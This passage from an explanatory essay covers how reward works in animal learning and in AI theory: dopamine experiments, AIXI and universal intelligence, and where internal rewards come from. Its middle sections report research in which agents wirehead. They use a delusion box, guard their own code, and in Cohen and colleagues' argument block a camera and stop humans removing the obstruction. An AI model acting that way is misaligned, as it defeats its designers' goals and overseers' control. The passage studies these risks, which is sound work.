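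In 2013 Berridge and another colleague, Mike Robinson, showed how quickly wanting can change. Whenever a certain lever appeared, their rats received a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and they learned to back away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats badly short of salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it and nibbled it, although they had not yet tasted salt in their new condition. In the simple temporal-difference account, the lever's value is a stored average of past experience, all of it unpleasant, so it should have changed only after the rats had tasted the salt again and found it good.

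These results make the phrase "maximises reward" harder to apply to animals. If reward means pleasure, an addict who craves a drug without enjoying it is not maximising reward. If it means whatever the addict is drawn to, the addict is maximising it, but saying so adds little to the observation that the addict pursues the drug. A defender of the phrase can keep a single number in the learning equation and treat wanting and liking as two things that the brain computes from it or alongside it, as Dayan's account of liking does. This preserves the mathematics, but the animal need not enjoy, or even be drawn to, the quantity labelled reward.

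Dopamine sometimes looks more like wanting than like an error. Dudhabhate and Costa describe a 2013 discovery that dopamine in the striatum climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. For the robot in the corridor, with γ at 0.9, each step towards the crate brings an error of zero. But if the animal's estimates rise more steeply near the goal, say 4, 5, 7 and 10, the errors at successive steps are 0.5, 1.3 and 2. Theorists have used this kind of adjustment to explain the climb as an error. It reproduces the climb, but a learner would normally correct estimates that were wrong at every step, so theorists also have to explain why these ones persist.

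### Learning with no reward in sight

*The Dopamine Prediction Error* explains that, in the original theory, a cue takes on the value of the reward. An animal that has learned only that a light has a value of 0.875 can't tell from it whether food or water is coming. Researchers call this model-free learning. In model-based learning, the animal stores what tends to follow what and uses that to work out a cue's value when it needs to. Tolman's rats appeared to have done this when they learned a maze before it contained any food.

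Sharpe, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Dopamine transients are sufficient and necessary for acquisition of model-based associations*, examined whether dopamine contributes to this second kind of learning. They taught rats that one neutral cue, such as a tone, preceded another, such as a click. They then added a third neutral cue to the tone. Because the tone already predicted the click, the rats normally learned nothing about the added cue. When the researchers briefly activated dopamine neurons as the click began, the rats did learn to connect the added cue with the click. They showed this after the researchers paired the click with food, when they went looking for food on hearing the added cue. In another experiment, silencing the neurons between two neutral cues prevented the rats from learning that one preceded the other.

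No reward was present while the rats formed these connections, so there was no reward for the dopamine to signal an error about. Two further papers make it difficult to defend the reward account by arguing that the artificial burst simply gave the added cue some value. *Preconditioned cues have no value* found that rats would work to obtain a cue that had been followed directly by food, but not one linked to food only through another cue. In the three experiments of *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, cues that preceded artificial bursts of dopamine became linked to the events that followed them without gaining value of their own.

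The same group has since applied the idea to cues that come after a reward. In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning* (2022), Seitz, Hoang and colleagues found that rats learn specific facts about such a cue, and that silencing dopamine neurons between the reward and the cue prevents this learning. The group sees dopamine as a general teaching signal for many kinds of error.

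These studies interfered with dopamine, so they did not show whether the brain produces such signals on its own. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine in 14 rats with a fluorescent sensor. The rats experienced cue A followed by cue B, and cue C followed by cue D, with no food at any point. At first dopamine rose at every cue. The responses shrank with repetition, as they would if dopamine signalled novelty, but they shrank faster and further for B and D, which the rats could predict, than for A and C, which they could not.

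To separate prediction from familiarity, the researchers reversed the order of the cues partway through a session with five more rats, so that B came before A and D before C. The responses to B and D, which had almost vanished, returned at once, even though the rats already knew both cues well. When the researchers introduced food, dopamine in the same regions tracked reward prediction errors in the usual way.

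This is good evidence that dopamine carries errors about events with no value. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier interference experiments could still mean that dopamine only permits such learning and does not direct it, but that interpretation does not predict a response that depends on the order of the cues. A defender of the reward theory might say that an unexpected cue is slightly rewarding in itself. Reward would then include any surprise, and the theory would be open to Chomsky's complaint that it had become too loose to be proved wrong.

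### Errors about actions

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a different kind of error in the tail of the striatum, towards the back. Their mice heard a burst of tones and had to go to a port on the left or right, depending on whether the tones were mostly high or mostly low. Dopamine in the front part of the striatum responded to rewards, as the standard theory predicts. Dopamine in the tail rose when the mouse turned away from the side of the brain being recorded, and did not change significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than expected.

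The dopamine signal in the tail of the striatum seems to measure the difference between the action a mouse takes and the action its past behaviour would predict. The signal shrank as the mice learned which way to turn at each sound. It grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, even though the turn was the same, so it did not only record movement. Artificially boosting the signal made the mice more likely to repeat the same turn at the same sound later, but they neither sought out nor avoided a place where they received the stimulation.

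This result calls for some caution because the researchers excluded eight mice whose supposed tail signals did respond to reward. They reasoned that nobody had seen such responses there before and that the fibres had probably missed their target. They examined brain tissue to check this, but excluding these mice still made it more likely that they would find no reward signals in the tail.

Action errors can only teach an animal to repeat what it already does. In the computer model that Greenstreet and colleagues built, a learner with only action errors never mastered the task, because it began by going left and right at random and kept doing so. A learner with only reward errors succeeded, and one with both succeeded faster, because it used reward errors to find the right response and action errors to make that response a habit. Mice showed a similar pattern. Silencing cells in the tail of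 the striatum had little effect early in training, and consistently disrupted the mice's choices only once they were right more than about 65 per cent of the time.

The study therefore counts against the idea that dopamine carries a single reward quantity, but reward remains essential to learning the task. The study also explains how an animal can keep doing something that is no longer rewarded, since repetition can maintain a habit after the reward that started it is gone.

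### Looking back from the reward

A more radical challenge concerns the part of the striatum where the reward account had its best support. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argue that animals learn by looking backwards. When an animal gets food, it searches its memory for what came before. If a light preceded food more often than expected by chance, the light is probably a cause of food. On this account, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning.

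Looking forwards from a cue to a reward can give a very different answer from looking backwards from the reward to the cue. Suppose food always follows a light, but nine out of ten pieces of food arrive without it. The light then predicts food with certainty, even though it comes before only a tenth of the food. Jeong and colleagues devised eleven tests in which the forward-looking and backward-looking accounts made different predictions about dopamine in mice, and they report that their own backward-looking account did better in all of them.

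In one test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, about 12 seconds apart on average. Under the reward-error account, the first drops should have caused the largest dopamine response, because the mice had no reason to expect them. Instead, the response grew over successive drops in every mouse and then levelled off. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they did not need time to learn that sugar is good.

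Another test lengthened the delay between a cue and the sugar from 3 seconds to 9. The mice adjusted their licking to the new delay. Their dopamine response to the cue should have shrunk if it reflected a discounted value, but it did not shrink significantly. In a third test, one cue led to a second cue and then to sugar, and the researchers suppressed dopamine between the second cue and the sugar. Every mouse learned, although the researchers' temporal-difference model predicted no learning.

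They also looked for the pattern in the middle column of the table above. If values spread backwards one moment at a time, a bump of dopamine should move gradually from the food towards the cue during training. They did not see one. Another laboratory reported this gradual shift in the same year, and the disagreement has not been settled.

Researchers who favour the forward-looking account have replied with their own experiments. Qian and colleagues added extra rewards to a task, some unannounced and some following a different cue. Neither kind followed the original cue, so on the backward-looking account both should weaken that cue's link with reward equally. The unannounced rewards weakened it more. Temporal-difference learning can explain this, because unannounced rewards raise the value of being in the box, so the cue signals a smaller improvement. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective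 learning* answers that the animals may have treated the two cues as similar, so announced rewards would have partly protected the original link. That is possible, but it adds an assumption to save a theory, and critics of reward errors accuse the other side of doing the same.

Related work continues to challenge the standard account. Garr, Cheng, Jeong and colleagues (2024) found in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies* that dopamine follows changes in how far a particular reward depends on a particular cue. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that animals learned more from each reward when the rewards were further apart. This offset the smaller number of rewards, so the total training time needed stayed the same while the number of rewards varied twentyfold. An algorithm that makes a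 fixed correction after each reward should instead learn more when there are more rewards.

Even if this account is right, reward remains important, because food and other meaningful events trigger the search for causes. But the dopamine signal would no longer represent how much better things went than the animal had predicted.

### How far the reward account can stretch

Theorists have modified the reward account in two main ways. One replaces the single value with several that run in parallel. A rat might store a lever's value as 5 for food and 0 for water, and a spout's as 0 for food and 3 for water. When hungry, it uses only the food values and goes to the lever. When thirsty, it uses only the water values and goes to the spout. Its preference changes without new learning, which accounts for the rats that suddenly wanted salt and the thirsty animal that worried Schultz and colleagues.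 Different dopamine neurons could carry the errors for different values. Dudhabhate and Costa think such models can explain several awkward findings, including dopamine responses when one reward replaces another that the animal likes equally well.

The other way is to give the learner a richer idea of the situation it is in. If a light is followed by food in the morning but not in the afternoon, a learner that represents the light will keep making errors unless it also represents the time of day. An animal's errors therefore depend on how it divides the world into situations, which nobody can observe directly. Jeong and colleagues concede that some set of situations might make the reward account fit their data. Much as Chomsky complained about Skinner's stimuli, they object that theorists can choose any set they like, so the account cannot currently be proved false.

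Neither modification easily explains learning about neutral cues. Costa and colleagues point out that however many values a model has, each is the value of something that matters to the animal, so the model gives dopamine no role in learning that one meaningless sound follows another. A more detailed representation of the situation allows a better estimate of reward, but when there is no reward, the estimate and the prediction error are both zero.

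The 2026 review by Dudhabhate and Costa makes much the same distinction. They regard the finding that dopamine signals can closely resemble reward prediction errors as one of the most replicated in neuroscience, and they think several later discoveries require only changes to the model. But they see learning without any reinforcement as a case where "reconciliation seems impossible", and they expect the temporal-difference account to be either significantly improved or abandoned. Costa led the 2025 experiments on neutral cues and is therefore a participant in the dispute. In the alternative they discuss most favourably, dopamine still signals prediction errors, but errors about value are only one kind.

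## Intelligence defined as reward earned, 2000 to 2026

The dopamine experiments test whether animals learn from a reward signal. A separate line of work in theoretical computer science defines an agent's intelligence by how much reward it can earn across many environments. This work began in 2000, when the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described AIXI, an ideal agent designed to earn as much reward as possible in an environment it knows nothing about.

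### Every possible environment at once

AIXI models its environment as a computer program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. Any such program might be the true one, so AIXI starts with all of them as candidates.

Suppose an agent can press Up or Down, and a correct press on step k earns a reward of 2⁻ᵏ (1/2 on the first step, 1/4 on the second, and so on). One program rewards Up, another rewards Down, and a third rewards any press that differs from the previous one, so it gives no reward on the first step.

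AIXI gives each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is a form of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the facts is the best. If the three programs were 2, 3 and 4 bits long (real ones would be much longer), their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. AIXI then drops every program that conflicts with its history so far, and follows the policy π that makes this sum largest:

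Σ 2^(−length of q) × V(π, q)

Here q ranges over the remaining programs, and V(π, q) is the total reward π would earn from then on if q were the true environment.

In the example, AIXI presses Up first because the program that rewards Up has the most weight. If it receives 1/2, only that program fits, and it presses Up forever. If it receives nothing, it presses Down, which earns a reward under both remaining programs. On the third step, pressing Down again earns a reward under the second program, while returning to Up earns one under the third. AIXI presses Down because the second program has twice the weight. It can then identify its environment from the result.

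Nobody can build AIXI, because no algorithm can work out the length of the shortest program for every environment, and the planning would be far too slow even if one could. Hutter offered AIXI as a standard of perfect performance.

### A score for any agent

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) turned this standard into a measure. They collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and summarised what they had in common as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To test an agent on this, an examiner has to give it a goal. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words would rule out dogs and cats. They therefore added a channel that carries a reward. They used reward because it was the most flexible way to set a goal, and did not present it as a discovery about minds.

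The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every computable environment μ whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that describes it, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ.

For example, one agent might alternate, pressing Up, Down, Up, Down. Another might start with Up, repeat any press that earns a reward and switch after any press that doesn't. Their scores in the three environments above are as follows.

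| Environment | Weight | Alternating agent | Switching agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for Up | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Pays for Down | 1/8 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Pays for a change | 1/16 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Weighted total | | 0.240 | 0.333 |

The switching agent scores as more intelligent, although it does worse in the third environment. AIXI would score 0.336, the highest score possible here for an agent that doesn't know in advance which environment it is in.

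The measure gives sensible results in some simple cases. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can do only one thing, and a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward scores higher. Legg and Hutter were unsure how well people would score, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. They suggested estimating scores by testing agents on a random sample of environments. Legg and Veness worked on estimating the measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), and noted that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward.

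The definition ignores what goes on inside the agent, but an agent can't earn the most reward unless its behaviour reflects something about its environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. If an observer initially knows nothing about an environment with n states and m actions, learning the best policy for a reward gives the observer n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 20 bits. This is a modest amount because the best policy reveals which action is best in each state but little about what the other actions would have done.

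The weights are more controversial. Legg and Hutter defend them with a story. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and points to each in turn, asking "Yes or no?" Each "yes" wins the note. By the thirteenth note any intelligent player says "yes", but this time the questioner shoots them. An unintelligent player who says "no" survives by luck. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means doing what is likely to succeed, and that judging what is likely requires some prior assumption, such as Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The story shows that an agent needs some prior assumption, but not that the assumption should be a preference for short programs.

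### The choice of machine

The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure length on a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. On a different machine, the three toy programs might be 4, 5 and 1 bits long. The alternating agent would then score 0.302 and the switching agent 0.245, reversing their ranking.

Legg and Hutter knew the ranking could change, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. There was some basis for this, since changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes when the task is only to predict a sequence. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI has no such guarantee.

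They took an arbitrary policy, such as doing nothing, and described an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but sends it to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever, if it ever departs from the policy. A suitable reference machine gives this environment about 99 per cent of the weight. Since the environment looks ordinary until the agent departs from the policy, an agent that never does so sees no evidence against it. AIXI therefore expects a departure to earn at most about 1 per cent of the maximum reward. It will follow the policy for as long as it expects to earn more than that by doing so, even if a different action would immediately earn a much larger reward.

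An AIXI built on such a machine can score close to the minimum when another machine is used to measure its intelligence. Any policy that a computer can carry out scores close to the maximum on some machine. Leike and Hutter point out that on some machines, doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy.

They also undermined an earlier result in AIXI's favour, that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one, by showing that the same is true of every policy. This is because wherever a rival policy acts differently, there is a possible environment that rewards the original policy's choice forever and punishes the rival's.

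Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, so insisting on one does not yet solve the problem. Requiring that ordinary programs stay short isn't enough, because a machine can keep AIXI following a prescribed policy until its expected reward falls below a thousandth of the maximum while making ordinary programs only 10 bits longer. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) added a prior that stops a time-limited version of AIXI from acting at all.

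AIXI still learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may never try the others. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the finding that a bad prior can stop AIXI from ever converging on the best behaviour, and notes that extra exploration helps. Leike and Hutter describe one exploring agent that does well in the long run whatever the machine, but it has to take actions that it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this long-run standard by falling into a trap where nothing it does matters.

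The measure therefore still ranks agents once someone has chosen a machine. But that choice amounts to an opinion about which environments are likely, so two people with different opinions can rank the same agents in opposite orders without either making a mistake.

### Taking over the reward

Legg and Hutter also saw a difficulty with the source of the reward. In their framework it comes from the environment, whereas a person's pain on touching something hot comes from inside the person. However, if the reward were inside the agent and under its control, a perfect agent could give itself the maximum forever, which they compared to taking drugs. They thought a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that judges the state of the environment and issues rewards, but for simplicity they left that system in the environment.

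An agent in the real world may be able to reach the system that supplies its reward. *Delusion Box*, a short reference article, credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with an early argument that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward channel. Researchers often call this wireheading, by analogy with electrodes implanted in the brain, like those in Olds and Milner's rats.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, added a "delusion box" to the environment. The box sits between the world and the agent's senses, and the agent can program it to change what comes through. They asked which of four AIXI-like agents would use it.

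Once the reward-seeking agent is confident enough that the box exists, it sets the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will do this by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists.

The second agent has a fixed goal, which it counts as achieved when it receives certain observations. It programs the box to show it those observations, because this is quicker than changing the world. The third tries to predict its next observation, so it has the box produce something easy to predict. Both agents stop observing the real world, whereas the reward-seeking agent needs to fake only its reward and can still observe everything else.

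The fourth agent seeks knowledge and gains the most from observations that rule out many possible environments. It learns nothing from a display it programmed itself, so it has no reason to keep using the box.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agents' code. This gives the reward-seeking agent a reason to protect its code, since a damaged agent might stop collecting its faked reward. In a simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent behaves the same as one whose only aim is to preserve its own code. Ring and Orseau present these results as statements supported by arguments, and prove only some of them. The knowledge-seeking agent isn't much use for practical work either, because it has no reason to do a task once it can learn nothing more from it.

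Under Legg and Hutter's measure, an environment with a delusion box is one more computable environment, and an agent scores well there by using the box. Some behaviour that the agent's designers would regard as complete failure therefore counts as intelligent.

### Six assumptions about a camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that this failure is likely even when the designers know exactly what they want. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and a computer reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

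The reward may depend on the number on the box or on the number that reaches the camera, and both hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. The agent could test them by holding a piece of paper marked "1" in front of the lens. The reward would go to 1, and the agent would then do best by keeping the paper there and stopping anyone from taking it away. Cohen and Hutter concluded in The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival.

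The argument depends on six assumptions, one of which is that the agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about how its environment works. A program that knows only chess positions will never form a hypothesis about a camera, so the argument applies only to more general agents, which are the ones Cohen and colleagues have in mind.

The agent must also understand the benefits and drawbacks of learning, and act rationally on them. Leike and Hutter's obedient AIXI is a difficult case for this requirement, because it acts rationally given its own beliefs yet never experiments. An agent that maximises only its next reward would also have little reason to run a test whose benefits come later.

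The third assumption is that the agent has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers prefer. AIXI could have such a bias by accident, because it gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. If the camera hypothesis took 20 more bits to describe than the preferred one, it would start out about a million times less likely. But the camera hypothesis might just as well be shorter, and designers would have to know which is shorter before relying on the bias.

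The agent must also be able to test the two hypotheses without losing much reward, whichever is true. Covering a lens for a second loses almost none. The designers could increase the loss by shutting down any agent that touches the camera, though this works only if they can recognise every possible test.

The fifth assumption is that an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument could rule out. That is a lot to infer from the lack of an argument. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* objects that the assumption fails for systems whose actions are restricted, but adds that internet access would make many complex actions possible.

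Finally, a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat a less capable one in a contest, if winning is possible. The people guarding the camera are the less capable side. But they may have a large head start, and a beginner can beat a chess champion who starts without a queen and both rooks. Other AI systems could also help them.

None of the six assumptions is absurd, but the argument needs all of them. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be about 26 per cent, which is well short of proof but would still be alarming to anyone about to switch on such an agent. The argument also concerns agents that plan to maximise the reward they receive, and whether training produces such agents is a separate question.

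Cohen and colleagues discuss several possible solutions, including agents that maximise only near-term reward, agents that imitate people and agents that avoid risk. They have concerns about each approach.

### Caring about the world instead of the signal

A more direct response is to replace the agent's reward channel with a utility function. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed agents that rank whole possible histories by the utility function they have now, so they gain nothing by writing a large number into a register. Dewey also described an agent that is unsure which utility function is right and learns about it from experience.

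But a history contains only the agent's actions and observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent had a utility function over its observations and still used the delusion box. A utility function that also depends on actions could penalise tampering, but someone would have to specify what counts as tampering. For the agent that learns its utility function, someone would have to specify what counts as evidence about the right one.

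In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed that an agent first build a model of the world from its history, then apply its utility function to that model. Suppose a cleaning robot considers gluing a photograph of a tidy office over its lens. Its model includes the glue and the photograph, and predicts that the office will still be dirty, so the plan scores low. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard presents this approach as the natural way to avoid wireheading.

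Hibbard's approach requires the agent to have an accurate model. He replies that an agent with a bad model has more basic problems, since someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. That is fair, but even an accurate model can be unreadable. The designers write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they need some way to pick out a concept such as "dirty" in whatever terms the agent ends up using.

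*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) formalises the more general idea by replacing AIXI's reward total with a utility function over histories. Some utility functions allow no best policy. For example, suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it on step t is worth 1 − 1/t. Waiting one more step is always better, so no policy is best, and an agent that always waits gets nothing. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists if the function is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make very little difference to the utility.

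Wyeth and Hutter also have to deal with programs that stop producing output partway through. AIXI can't exclude these, because no algorithm can identify them all. The end of the output can be interpreted as the agent's death, or as the point after which the program makes no further predictions. For the second interpretation, they explore a cautious rule under which the agent assumes the worst possible continuation.

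Whether the gap is read as death or as ignorance can change what the agent should do. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a one-in-two chance of ending the output first. Rewards count for half on the first step, a quarter on the second and so on. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. If the end of the output means death, always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, so action 1 is better. The cautious rule instead assumes the lowest possible reward, which is 1 in this environment, on every step from the point where the output ends. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, so action 2 is better. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that treating the gap as ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst.

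Their agent can pursue many more goals than AIXI, but its utility function still applies to actions and observations. The mathematics guarantees that a best policy exists for a given function, but it doesn't help anyone write a function about the office itself rather than the camera's view of it.

### Whose reward counts

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, asks whether any definition based on reward could be used to compare the intelligence of people and machines. Chen finds problems with both external rewards, which someone else provides, and internal rewards, which arise within the agent.

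Chen's first objection to external reward uses the experiment in which children could have more marshmallows if they waited. If we score an agent at every step, a greedy child who eats at once looks more intelligent than a patient one. If we score only the final result, we can't tell foresight from luck. This does little damage to Legg and Hutter's measure, which counts total reward and averages it over so many environments that luck should matter little. Chen's other, more serious objection is that a child who dislikes marshmallows will do badly on the test for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Similarly, a person playing a puzzle game may give up some points to have more fun, while a program only tries to maximise the score.

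Internal rewards would solve that problem, but nobody can measure a person's internal reward or put it on the same scale as a machine's. Internal rewards can also favour behaviour that few people would call intelligent. Chen imagines a laundry robot that gets its reward from cleaning dirty clothes, so it dirties clean ones to wash them again. If the internal reward comes from avoiding surprise, as in the free energy principle, the best plan may be to sit in a dark room.

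Chen also thinks the definition of intelligence as success across many environments is too broad. Tardigrades survive freezing and enormous pressure, and some viruses infect several species, but hardly anyone considers them intelligent. Chen instead defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. The second part is necessary because Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent predicted extremely well by arranging to see nothing interesting. But we can't tell whether an agent has benefited without some standard of what is good for it, and Legg and Hutter introduced reward as that standard.

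## Where an agent's own rewards and goals come from, 2004 to 2026

Legg and Hutter could let the environment supply the reward because they imagined an examiner who sends it. Animals have no examiner, so if one outcome is better than another for an animal, something inside the animal has to make it so. The sugar molecule that reaches an animal's tongue carries no reward value, and the same grass is a meal to a cow but of little use to a cat.

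In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) call the usual diagram of reinforcement learning, in which reward passes from the environment to the agent, "seriously misleading" as a picture of an animal. In their own diagram, the organism contains both the part that learns and a "critic" that computes the reward. The reward comes from outside the learning part but always from within the animal, so even the reward for food is internal.

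The necessity claim is that any intelligent system must compute an internal reward. The argument is that such a system has to choose good actions over bad ones, which requires a standard of good and bad, and the outside world doesn't provide one. On this view, a system without an internal reward has no goals, which Sutton also holds.

### A reward or only a standard

The argument shows that an intelligent system needs some standard for choosing, but its last step goes too far, because a stream of rewards is only one kind. For example, a hiker who wants to reach a hut before dark can reject every route that takes too long and pick any of the others, without receiving any reward along the way.

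Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the words of a language. A reward of 7 gets its meaning only from the ranking of policies that the whole set of rewards produces, and different rewards can produce the same ranking. The can-collecting robot would have the same preferences if its rewards for the nearby can and the crate were 20 and 100 instead of 2 and 10. On this view the ranking is the goal, and the reward is one way of writing it down. Rewards are convenient because efficient algorithms can work out the best policy from them, but people can also write goals as logical formulas or as thresholds for what is good enough.

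Some theories leave out the reward function. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) define a goal as a ranking of the experiences that different policies are likely to produce. Someone who only wants to get to the park can treat all routes there as the same. If they also want a coffee, they have to distinguish the routes that pass the café from those that don't. Standard reinforcement learning first describes the situations and then attaches rewards to them, whereas here the goal determines which situations are worth telling apart. *Where do goals come from?* (2014) presents a way to convert any reinforcement learning problem into one of reducing the distance to a goal.

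A defender of the necessity claim can reply that an agent learns nothing from a ranking. An animal that learns by trial and error needs feedback about how each trial went, and a number is the simplest kind. This is a good reason to expect rewards in creatures that learn this way, but a weaker one for a system that learns how its environment works by watching, as Tolman's rats seemed to, and then plans. The defender could also count any standard as a reward, but then a thermostat's set temperature would qualify, and the claim would no longer be very informative about intelligence.

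### The reward that serves fitness best

If an animal computes its own reward, evolution presumably shaped the computation. Singh and colleagues used simulations to show that rewarding exactly what raises fitness, meaning success in surviving and reproducing, can serve fitness less well than a different reward.

They defined the best reward by a search. Take an agent with a fixed way of learning, a range of environments it might be born into, and a fitness function F that scores a whole life. For each candidate reward function r, let the agent live many lives, learning from r each time. The best reward function is the one with the highest average fitness:

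r* = the r that maximises the average of F(h)

Here h is the history of one life spent learning from r. The agent never receives F. It only ever learns from r.

In the first simulation, the agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners varied from life to life. Eating made the agent full for one step, and each such step added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with probability 0.1 at each step.

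The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on hunger and thirst. The best one gave these rewards at each step:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent therefore gained 0.04 per step by not being thirsty, although drinking did not directly increase its fitness. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one included some penalty for thirst, and 0.04 was about the ideal size. A drink kept thirst away for ten steps on average, so it was worth about 0.4, a little less than the 0.51 gained by going from hungry to full. If the penalty was much larger, the agent drank too much and ate too little.

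The thirst penalty helps because the agent has limited time to learn. In theory, its learning algorithm eventually finds the best policy for any reward, so an agent rewarded only for eating would eventually discover that it must drink first. Penalising thirst from birth means that each agent doesn't have to discover this for itself. Evolution can build in what stays the same across environments, such as the need to drink, but each agent still has to learn what differs from life to life, such as where the water is.

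The second simulation produced something like play. The grid held two boxes, and a closed box normally contained food. The agent had to open a box and eat on the next step, or the food would escape. In one version the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did then could raise its fitness. The best of 54,000 reward functions still made opening boxes slightly rewarding. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes and could feed themselves as soon as food appeared. Agents with a fitness-based reward began to learn that boxes mattered only after food appeared in them.

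The researchers chose which features a reward could depend on, including the state of the boxes. The search therefore produced a reward for opening boxes rather than a general curiosity. It was also an exhaustive computer search, not an evolutionary process. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) comes closer to evolution, with agents that inherit a slightly altered copy of a parent's reward function, learn from it, and die of hunger or old age.

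These results mean that an animal can maximise its reward without maximising its fitness, even when evolution has worked perfectly. They also show why an animal that learns would benefit from an internal reward. They don't show that it needs one, because every agent in the simulations learned from rewards and the experiments compared only different reward functions.

### Reward as a return to balance

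The search finds good rewards but doesn't show how a body might compute them. *Where does value come from?* (Juechems and Summerfield) discusses theories in which animals track their current and desired internal states. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) gives an exact rule of this type, which revives Hull's drive-reduction theory.

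Each bodily quantity, such as blood sugar or temperature, has a set point. The drive D measures how far the body is from all its set points together:

D = (Σ |set point − current level|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The sum covers all the quantities, and n and m are constants that control how sharply the drive grows. The reward of an outcome is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose an animal's energy is 3 units below its set point, its water is exactly right, n is 4 and m is 2. The drive is √(3⁴), or 9. A snack that adds 1 unit of energy lowers the drive to √(2⁴), or 4, so its reward is 5. The second snack brings a reward of 3 and the third 1. The fourth brings −1 because it pushes energy above the set point, so the same food can be a reward or a punishment. If the animal is also 3 units short of water at the start, the first snack lowers the drive from 12.7 to 9.8, so thirst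 reduces that snack's reward from 5 to 2.9.

Keramati and Gutkin proved that if an animal discounts the future, getting the most reward by this rule also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points over time. The result fails without discounting. Suppose one animal's shortfall goes from 3 to 2 to 1. Its rewards are 5 and 3, a total of 8. Another animal's shortfall grows from 3 to 5 before a large meal brings it to 1. Its rewards are −16 and 24, which also total 8. The intermediate drive is subtracted in the first reward and added back in the second, so the total doesn't depend on how close the animal came to starving. If γ is 0.9, the totals are 7.7 and 5.6, so the safer course earns more reward.

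They see this as a reason animals discount. But the result depends on defining reward as a change in the drive. If the reward at each step were minus the drive itself, an animal that didn't discount would also avoid the dangerous course.

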